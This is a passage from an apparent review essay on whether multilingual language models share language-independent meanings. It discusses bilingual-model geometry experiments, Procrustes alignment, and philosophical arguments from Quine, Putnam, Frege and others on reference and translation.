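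The test placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red–white or individualism–collectivism. For example, it measured where "wedding dress" falls between "red" and "white". If x_w is the vector of concept w and uᵢ is a vector of length 1 pointing from one end of contrast i to the other, the disagreement between models a and b is

Dᵢ = (1/1000) Σ_w |x_wᵃ · uᵢᵃ − x_wᵇ · uᵢᵇ|.

Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random numbers, so the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between such runs from the disagreement between a bilingual and an English-only model. A result above zero means that the bilingual model differs from the English-only model by more than this run-to-run variation.

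This subtraction does not control for the amount of English or the length of training, so the study made four comparisons for each language:

| Matched between the models | English documents | Median excess | Disagreement between English-only runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | same | 0.16 | 2.26 |
| Amount of English | different | 0.18 | 2.26 |
| Total training | same | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Total training | different | 0.32 | 3.20 |

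The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons but small, with medians only 7–17% of the disagreement between English-only runs. That disagreement varied between pairs of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in the first two rows and 0.30 in the last two. All the comparisons also depend on the same few English-only models. If those happened to be unusually similar, the excess would be too high for every language.

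The controls also don't fully isolate the effect of the second language. When the amount of English is the same, the bilingual model trains for twice as long, and when total training is the same, it sees half as much English. Neither difference alone can explain all four rows, but longer training could explain the first two, and less English could explain the last two. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would show how much of the excess these differences can produce.

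#### What the alignment step adds

Before comparing two models, the researchers fitted a Procrustes rotation on 3,000 other English words. No rotation can change the excess, because the measure, like CKA, depends only on dot products within each model. The average excess was therefore 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation on token embeddings or on hidden states. A more flexible linear map, which can change the excess, raised the average to 0.580.

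The average excess was only 0.014 in the token embeddings. In the hidden states, it was largest in the middle layers, where many other studies find the most sharing between languages. The excess had appeared by the first saved checkpoint, a sixth of the way through the bilingual models' training.

The effect is not limited to cultural concepts. Most of the 1,000 concepts came from fields such as religion, food and law, but 100 ordinary physical words, including body parts, shifted at least as much (0.483 compared with 0.386).

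The study also gives examples of concepts that moved towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. But each bilingual condition had only one training run, and individual concepts can move far between runs by chance. The study did not test whether the shifts change what the models write.

### Concepts that may resist alignment

In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) make the stronger claim that some concepts cannot be aligned faithfully. Their candidates include honorifics, evidentials (grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something) and words whose meanings have changed over centuries. They do not claim that translation is indeterminate in general.

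Hsieh and Lian's main example is the Mandarin expression *xīnkǔ le*, often translated as "good job". A superior can say it to a subordinate, colleagues to each other, or a customer to someone providing a service, and it can also be ironic. Hsieh and Lian represent an expression as a cloud of hidden states, one for each use. A translation may match the centre of the cloud but lose the distinctions within it. They call a pair of expressions unalignable if no map between their clouds both matches the centres and preserves which uses are close to each other, within chosen tolerances.

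This definition is weaker than the claim about concepts because it applies to a pair of expressions. Where a Mandarin speaker would say *xīnkǔ le*, an English speaker might say "good job" to a subordinate and "thank you" to a courier. Each use could have a close English match even if no single English phrase matches them all. A model that represents each use in context would not have to merge them.

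Hsieh and Lian propose four measures of unalignability but do not apply them to individual concepts, and they illustrate the *xīnkǔ le* example with clouds of synthetic points. Their evidence is indirect and comes from a small test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten sentences in each of 204 languages. Translation quality was significantly related to a language's family and to how much data exists for it, but not to its script. However, language families differ in how much data they have, and the test did not single out honorifics or similar expressions.

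Their other evidence concerns Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. In nine models, the activation patterns for Yami resembled those for related languages. But training restricted to neurons that seemed specific to Yami improved translation no more reliably than training random neurons. Hsieh and Lian interpret this to mean that a model can encode information that an intervention cannot use. However, both methods also trained the attention layers without restriction, which could have masked a difference between them. The resemblance also correlated strongly with the amount of training text (0.879). The experiment tests a way of adapting models to a whole language, so it provides little evidence about particular concepts.

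### Meaning, topic or limited capacity

*Double Trouble* lists differences in word meaning and co-occurrence, and competition for the same parameters, as possible causes of the shifts it reports. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that a text's topic, genre and period can change the geometry without any difference in culture.

To control for topic, Lewis and colleagues analysed English essays that speakers of 35 languages had written in answer to the same language exam questions. Essays by people with the same first language were more alike than essays by people with different ones. The difference persisted among high-scoring essays but was smaller. Lewis and colleagues call this pattern a "semantic accent". Broad topic cannot explain the pattern, though writers from different countries may still choose different examples for the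 same question.

Training models on translated text could separate the effects of topic from those of word meaning. Chinese text may associate wedding dresses with red because many Chinese brides wear red, even if the Chinese word means the same as the English one. In a Chinese translation of an English novel, the dress is still white. But a Korean translator of the same novel still has to choose between *hyeong* (a male's older brother) and *oppa* (a female's older brother). If the second language's training text were translated from English, differences due to topic should mostly disappear, while those due to the range of meanings a word covers should remain.

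Researchers could measure the effect of limited capacity by using a clone of English as the second language, with text on the same topics. Any extra shift would have to come from the additional training or from learning a second set of tokens. If real languages caused larger shifts than the clone, that would be evidence that meaning or topic also has an effect. Competition for parameters should also matter less in larger models.

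Several training runs per language would also help. If Chinese consistently moved "wedding dress" towards red across runs, competition for parameters alone would be unlikely to explain the shift, because it gives no reason to expect a move towards red in particular.

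## Whether shared geometry amounts to language-independent meaning

Languages divide up the world differently, but for many everyday words the match between their vectors is close. It is tempting to conclude that a model which treats "dog" and "Hund" alike has a concept of a dog that belongs to neither English nor German. That conclusion needs an argument, which can run as follows:

1. Words and sentences that translate each other produce interchangeable internal states.
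2. The best explanation is that these states encode what the translations have in common.
3. What translations have in common is their meaning.
4. This meaning belongs to no particular language.

Experiments bear mainly on the first and last premises. The other two depend on what meaning is, which philosophers have long disputed.

### How interchangeable the states have to be

Patching experiments support the first premise best for common nouns, where a state averaged over several languages can make a model produce the right word in another language. The support is weaker elsewhere. For example, swapping the strengths of shared features often changed Gemma's predictions, and decoders trained on two clones of English could hardly use a fact from one clone when working in the other.

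How much a model shares across languages also depends on its training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) looked for concepts as curved regions rather than single directions, and measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same regions. The overlap beyond the baseline was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, and larger in Llama and Qwen. This comparison is a weak test, because a model that has hardly seen Mandarin has little to share between the two languages.

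Meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, also gives a philosophical reason to doubt that translations could ever be fully interchangeable. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure pointed out that English "sheep" contrasts with "mutton", while French "mouton" covers both the animal and the meat. If such contrasts are part of meaning, "sheep" and "mouton" differ in meaning even when they refer to the same animal, and hardly any word has an exact equivalent in another language.

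The usual reply is that communication requires only similar meanings. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that any two things are similar in some respect, so the reply is uninformative until someone specifies which respect matters. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) answers that vector spaces supply a precise measure of similarity. It compares words by their neighbours rather than their coordinates, so rotating the whole space does not change the result.

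Patching gives a more specific answer, because two states are similar in the relevant respect under it if the model produces the same output from either. By that standard, the states for "sheep" and "mouton" might be interchangeable in a sentence about a field but not in one about dinner. The first premise is then only approximately true, and only in particular contexts, so the conclusion can't be more exact than that.

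### Matching patterns of use

A simpler alternative to the second premise is that the network learned only which words occur near each other. "Dog" occurs near "bark", "leash" and "owner", and "Hund" occurs near their German translations. A network that learned only these patterns would produce matching geometry in the two languages, so we could explain the match without saying that the states encode meaning.

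On some theories of meaning, this is no objection, because a word's pattern of use is its meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend a version called conceptual role theory, in which a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts. Their main example is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or consist only of a barcode, so no list of stamps determines the concept. Roughly, people call something a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, the German word "Briefmarke" means the same as "postage stamp" if it relates to the German words for paying, letters and delivery as "postage stamp" relates to the English ones.

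Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell from a model's design or training data whether it has meanings, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Their evidence includes the finding that word vectors from separate languages can be matched without a dictionary. If they are right, studying a model's geometry is a sensible way to look for meaning.

But geometry may capture too little of a concept's role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close, but "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold". A similarity score such as CKA does not measure which sentences follow from which. Interventions come closer to testing a concept's role. For example,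 when researchers inserted a concept from another prompt into Claude 3.5 Haiku's processing, the model still correctly produced that concept's opposite.

Geometry may also capture more than meaning. If every pattern of use counts towards meaning, the Chinese and English words for "wedding dress" differ in meaning just because brides wear different colours. A role theorist could reply that being worn at a wedding is part of the meaning and being white is not. That reply requires a principled way to separate what belongs to a word's meaning from what people believe about the thing it names, and the philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is one.

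### Identical texts about different worlds

Other theories tie meaning to reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. "The evening star is a planet" is true because "the evening star" refers to Venus, which is a planet. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an argument by the logician Gottlob Frege to explain why reference can't be the whole of meaning. "The morning star" also refers to Venus, but people had to discover that the evening star is the morning star. Frege therefore distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to.

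Shared geometry might capture something like sense without determining what words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates this. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say the same things about what they call "water". Most philosophers who discuss the case conclude that the word still refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

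Suppose the two planets have produced letter-for-letter identical libraries, and a laboratory on each trains a network on its own library, starting from the same random numbers. The two networks end up with the same weights. The CKA between them is 1, no rotation is needed to align them, and every state in one is interchangeable with its counterpart in the other. But "water" still refers to a different substance on each planet. A perfect geometric match therefore does not guarantee the same reference, and the third premise fails if meaning includes reference.

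*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a similar case, in which two physically identical thinkers know the world only through text. The one on Earth refers to H₂O, and the one on Twin Earth refers to XYZ. According to the paper, if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why what they refer to could not depend on their surroundings in the same way.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a more extreme case. A community speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation, and texts in English* have exactly the same statistics as texts in English. A model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English.

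The interpretation probably could not be as different as they suppose. If "dog" referred to cabbages in English*, and its speakers mostly wrote the truth, "dog" would not keep occurring with "barks" unless "barks" also referred to something that cabbages do. The same would apply to "leash", "puppy" and thousands of other words. Twin Earth avoids this difficulty because XYZ behaves like water in every way that people write about. Text statistics therefore rule out most reinterpretations, but not those that preserve the whole pattern of which words occur together.

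Not everyone accepts that the two speakers in the Twin Earth case have different concepts. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) describes conflicting intuitions that they share a concept, because they are internally identical, and that they do not, because they are thinking about different substances. Someone who trusts only the first intuition can keep the third premise.

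"Water" and "Wasser" refer to the same substance, and a model's vectors for the two words match. On Putnam's view, the words share a referent because English and German speakers both interact with H₂O, so the matching vectors are at most evidence of that shared reference.

### Histories and intentions

Putnam's view might seem to imply that a model trained only on text can't refer to anything. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus might use the word "coconut" fluently but couldn't pick out a coconut.

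Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that ordinary speakers often can't do so either. In their example, Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he has referred to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about him is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would refer to nobody, because unlike Luke they don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

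A model's training text has the same history, so a model's words may refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model counts as part of the linguistic community. They find the obvious reasons for excluding it unconvincing, but they do not claim to have proved that its words refer.

Coelho Mollo (2023) defends a related position in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, arguing that some models, particularly those trained further on human feedback, have the causal and historical connections to the world that grounding requires, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes the more limited claim that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human language.

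These replies don't support the argument from shared geometry, because they explain reference by the history of words, and that history can vary while the geometry stays the same, as in the Twin Earth case. A model could also refer to dogs with both "dog" and "Hund" even if it represented the two languages in unrelated regions of its space.

Hattangadi and Schoubye reject the replies altogether. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models have none. For example, the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" in "A bat is stuck in the window" means an animal or sports equipment. They extend this to all words, because the same sounds could belong to many possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

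They accept that people can refer to things they know little about, but insist that this too requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that the required intention can only be very slight, such as going along with the community's usage, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

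In arguing against intentions in models, Hattangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has. This is true of the token's embedding but not of its hidden states, which depend on the surrounding words. Their stronger argument is that models learn by predicting tokens, which is very different from choosing words to express a belief. How much this difference matters depends on whether prediction can produce states that function as beliefs and intentions do.

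They also object to conceptual role theory, on which a model could be said to mean *and* by "and" if it infers "A" and "B" from "A and B", and the reverse. An electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with an output that is on only when both inputs are on, but the circuit is not about truth. A small pattern like this has many interpretations. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of interrelated words has far fewer, though still more than one.

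Even if Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion is about a model's outputs, while the argument from geometry is about its internal states. A state could carry information about dogs without the model asserting anything. Language-processing researchers are split on the broader question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of those surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

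### Quine's rival translations

Quine's argument threatens the third premise in another way. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without dictionaries or interpreters. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai" in other situations and seeing whether speakers agree.

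According to Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, Quine thought such tests could let a linguist translate sentences that people accept or reject based on what they currently observe. The linguist could also translate words such as "and" and "not", and identify sentences that speakers accept in all circumstances. To go further, the linguist has to divide sentences into words and guess an English equivalent for each. Quine claimed that rival sets of guesses could "fit the totality of speech behavior to perfection" and still give incompatible translations.

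For example, "gavagai" might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage. To decide between the translations, the linguist could point at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the expression translated as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then the answer "yes" would also fit "undetached part of a rabbit". A translator can always compensate for an unusual choice by adjusting other parts of the translation.

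A manual is a complete set of translations. Bostrom (1995) stresses in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that each manual works on its own, but that a translator can't switch between manuals from sentence to sentence.

Quine concludes that if two translation manuals succeed equally, no hidden fact makes one of them correct. This is a stronger claim than that the right translation is hard to find. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) explains that for Quine, saying that a foreign word refers to rabbits just means that a successful manual translates it as "rabbit". Someone who thinks that histories or intentions determine reference will reject this account of reference and say only that the evidence is incomplete.

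#### Four points in a square

A small example shows how the same problem arises in geometry. Suppose a model trained on English represents "north" as (0, 1), "east" as (1, 0), "south" as (0, −1) and "west" as (−1, 0). A separate German model has four vectors at the corners of an identical square. Since the orientation of each space is arbitrary, we can use only the shape to find out which words correspond. Four rotations map the square onto itself:

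| Rotation | north | east | south | west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Norden | Osten | Süden | Westen |
| 90° clockwise | Osten | Süden | Westen | Norden |
| 180° | Süden | Westen | Norden | Osten |
| 270° clockwise | Westen | Norden | Osten | Süden |

All four pairings fit perfectly, with a CKA of 1 and no error after rotation. If we also allow reflections, 8 of the 24 possible pairings preserve every distance. Like Quine's translation manuals, the rows can't be mixed. Taking "Norden" from the first row and "Süden" from the second would pair the neighbouring directions "north" and "east" with opposite ones.

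Real vocabularies are much less regular than a square. If we add "sunrise" at (2, 0), near "east", and "cold" at (0, 3), near "north", with their German translations in matching positions, only the correct pairing preserves all the distances. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) uses this principle to match concepts across two systems. With n concepts there are n! possible pairings, or 3,628,800 for just ten, and the method looks for the one that best aligns the two tables of similarities.

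Irregularity helps only if it is the same in both languages. Suppose the second model learned Spanish from Argentine texts, in which cold weather comes from the south. "Frío" ("cold") is then near "sur" ("south"), and the pairing with the best fit wrongly translates "north" as "sur", even though the fit is perfect. This is a Twin Earth case, since the two words have the same pattern of use in these texts but refer to opposite directions.

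With larger vocabularies, matching word vectors without a dictionary has had mixed success, depending on the languages and texts. So irregularity in the geometry can greatly reduce the number of pairings that fit, but the best fit may still be wrong.

#### What better matching leaves open

Even a perfect pairing of words across languages would not resolve the indeterminacy Quine described. It would match "gavagai" with "rabbit", but each word's position would be the same whether it referred to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. Adding more words or having a more irregular geometry would make no difference, because Quine's rival translation manuals are meant to fit every fact about use. Comparing vectors from text alone also relies on less evidence than Quine's linguist has, since the linguist can see the rabbit when a speaker says "gavagai".

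Whether this matters depends on the standard we set for meaning. Kupffer discusses a weaker standard, on which meaning is determinate if every question about which expressions are synonymous has one answer. Shape could in principle meet this standard. But Kupffer also points out that synonymy can change as a language grows. Two names count as synonyms if swapping them doesn't change the meaning of any existing sentence, but someone could later add a sentence whose meaning does change. Likewise, a model that represents two words identically might represent them differently if it were trained on more text.

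Joint training changes the problem because both languages use the same coordinates. When a patched state for the German word for "book" makes Llama 2 write "libro", the network is in effect using one particular translation manual. Quine could accept that the manual works and still deny that it is the only correct one. Evidence from inside the network would not have impressed him either, since he held that all the facts about linguistic meaning are public facts about behaviour. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) draws the opposite lesson from "gavagai". It argues that because the use of words leaves their meaning open, we should judge mutual understanding by whether two parties share a conceptual structure.

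Some philosophers think Quine exaggerated the indeterminacy of translation. Bostrom argues that it comes in degrees and is probably not very great. Hsieh and Lian think it is concentrated in certain kinds of expression, such as honorifics. On either view, shared geometry could be good evidence of shared meaning for words like "dog" and poor evidence for others.

### Correct use

Another objection is that meaning is normative, because a word's meaning determines how people ought to use it. Kripke argued that how someone is disposed to use a word can't settle this, since a person can be disposed to make mistakes. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues apply this point to language models. If a model has one internal representation of a concept but answers differently in each language, we may be able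 to describe it as following each language's norms. They conclude that the model's internal representations are not very important for questions about meaning.

Their example is knowing how to do something. In one story, a person who has never skied learns about skiing from books and videos. In another, a person gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any practice. Earlier research by Mizumoto had asked English and Japanese speakers whether these people know how to ski or sing. Mizumoto and colleagues put the same questions to chatbots in 2024, five times in each language:

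| | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who said yes | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Copilot, "yes" answers | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o, "yes" answers | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

People's answers are a problem for the third premise. DeepL and ChatGPT-4o translated the English and Japanese phrases for knowing how into each other and back again, so the phrases appear to be translation equivalents. But if the majority in each language is right about its own phrase, a true English sentence can have a false Japanese translation, which means the two sentences have different truth conditions. A defender of the premise can answer that the phrases are only near-equivalents, like "sheep" and "mouton", and that near-equivalents share part of their meaning.

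The chatbots' answers show that geometry from pretraining does not determine how a product uses a word. Copilot and ChatGPT-4o both used GPT-4o, yet Copilot followed the majority in each language, while ChatGPT-4o gave the same answer in both. Copilot was not fully consistent, as it did not follow the Japanese pattern in a third story, about swimming. Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the difference between the chatbots to further training by Microsoft and OpenAI. Such training can also change internal states, so the comparison doesn't show that identical states led to different answers.

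The normative objection limits the argument from geometry more than it refutes it. A person's brain states don't determine whether "know" is the right word either, but they help explain how the person uses it correctly. Shared states could help explain correct use by a model in the same way. The argument also relies on norms from the start, because its first premise is about translation equivalents, and competent translators decide what counts as one.

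### A shared space with an English bias

The fourth premise would be false if the shared space were really English. In models trained mostly on English, middle layers often correspond most closely to English words. Mizumoto and colleagues think a common representation would very likely reflect the large amount of English data and so not be neutral.

The simplest version of this objection is hard to defend, because even a small model trained on no English had features that were shared across its languages. A model can also be biased towards English words and still use the same concepts for all its languages.

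A model could also have a subtler bias, representing concepts without English words but still drawing the boundaries between them where English does. For example, it might have a single well-developed concept for "brother" and only faintly distinguish the Korean words for older and younger brothers. It might also apply the English standard for what counts as "knowing how to ski" to every language. Researchers could test for this bias by checking whether models trained mostly on Korean separate the Korean words for brothers more clearly in their middle layers than models trained mostly on English do.

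Researchers may also add their own bias when they interpret the models. Mizumoto and colleagues quote the linguists Cliff Goddard and Anna Wierzbicka, who warn that English-speaking scholars often frame hypotheses in terms such as "altruism" that have no precise equivalent in many languages. Labeling a feature with an English word may likewise make it look more English, or more universal, than it is.

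"Belonging to no particular language" is also a weaker claim than "independent of language". A concept that a model shares across German, French and Spanish belongs to none of them in particular, but the model may have it only because all three have a word for it.

### An interlingua is not a language of thought

Mizumoto and colleagues also mention the idea that models think in a universal inner language. This resembles Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, but it requires much more than an interlingua, which only has to represent what a sentence and its translation have in common. One vector per sentence would be enough for that, even if nobody could divide the vector into meaningful parts.

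Fodor proposed that we think in mental symbols that combine by rules, much as words do in sentences. Someone who can think that the dog bit the man can therefore think that the man bit the dog, because both thoughts use the same symbols in different roles. Fodor also held that concepts are mostly innate. Language models give no reason to believe this, since their representations come from training.

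A simple sum of word vectors could not work as a language of thought, because

v(dog) + v(bite) + v(man) = v(man) + v(bite) + v(dog).

A system would also have to mark the roles, for instance by using different vectors for the dog as the biter and the dog as the one bitten. A transformer can do this because its hidden states depend on position and context, but that doesn't imply that it uses the same scheme for every sentence and every language.

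In some interventions, researchers could change parts separately, such as a concept, the operation applied to it, or the tense of a translation. This is limited evidence of combinable parts, but it doesn't establish a general system in which any concept can fill any role. Most of the patching evidence concerns single words. The case for something like an interlingua is therefore considerably stronger than the case for a language of thought.

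### Bilingual people

Mathewson describes a similar debate in psychology about whether bilinguals draw on one store of concepts that doesn't depend on language or on a separate network of words for each language. Even if people do use a single store, that would not settle the question for models, because a person can connect "dog" and "Hund" by seeing the same animal, whereas a text-only model has to connect them through text.

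*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) notes that bilingual people can learn a fact in one language and state it in another, while language models often struggle to do so. If using knowledge across languages is part of having a shared concept, many models have at best a partial version of the shared concepts that bilingual people have.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) argues that both brains and language models pick up a conceptual structure shared across languages, because people everywhere describe the same world. It warns against treating this as evidence for universal properties of language. The material was a French book in professional translation, which may have made the languages look more alike than they are, and the multilingual analyses relied mostly on Indo-European languages.
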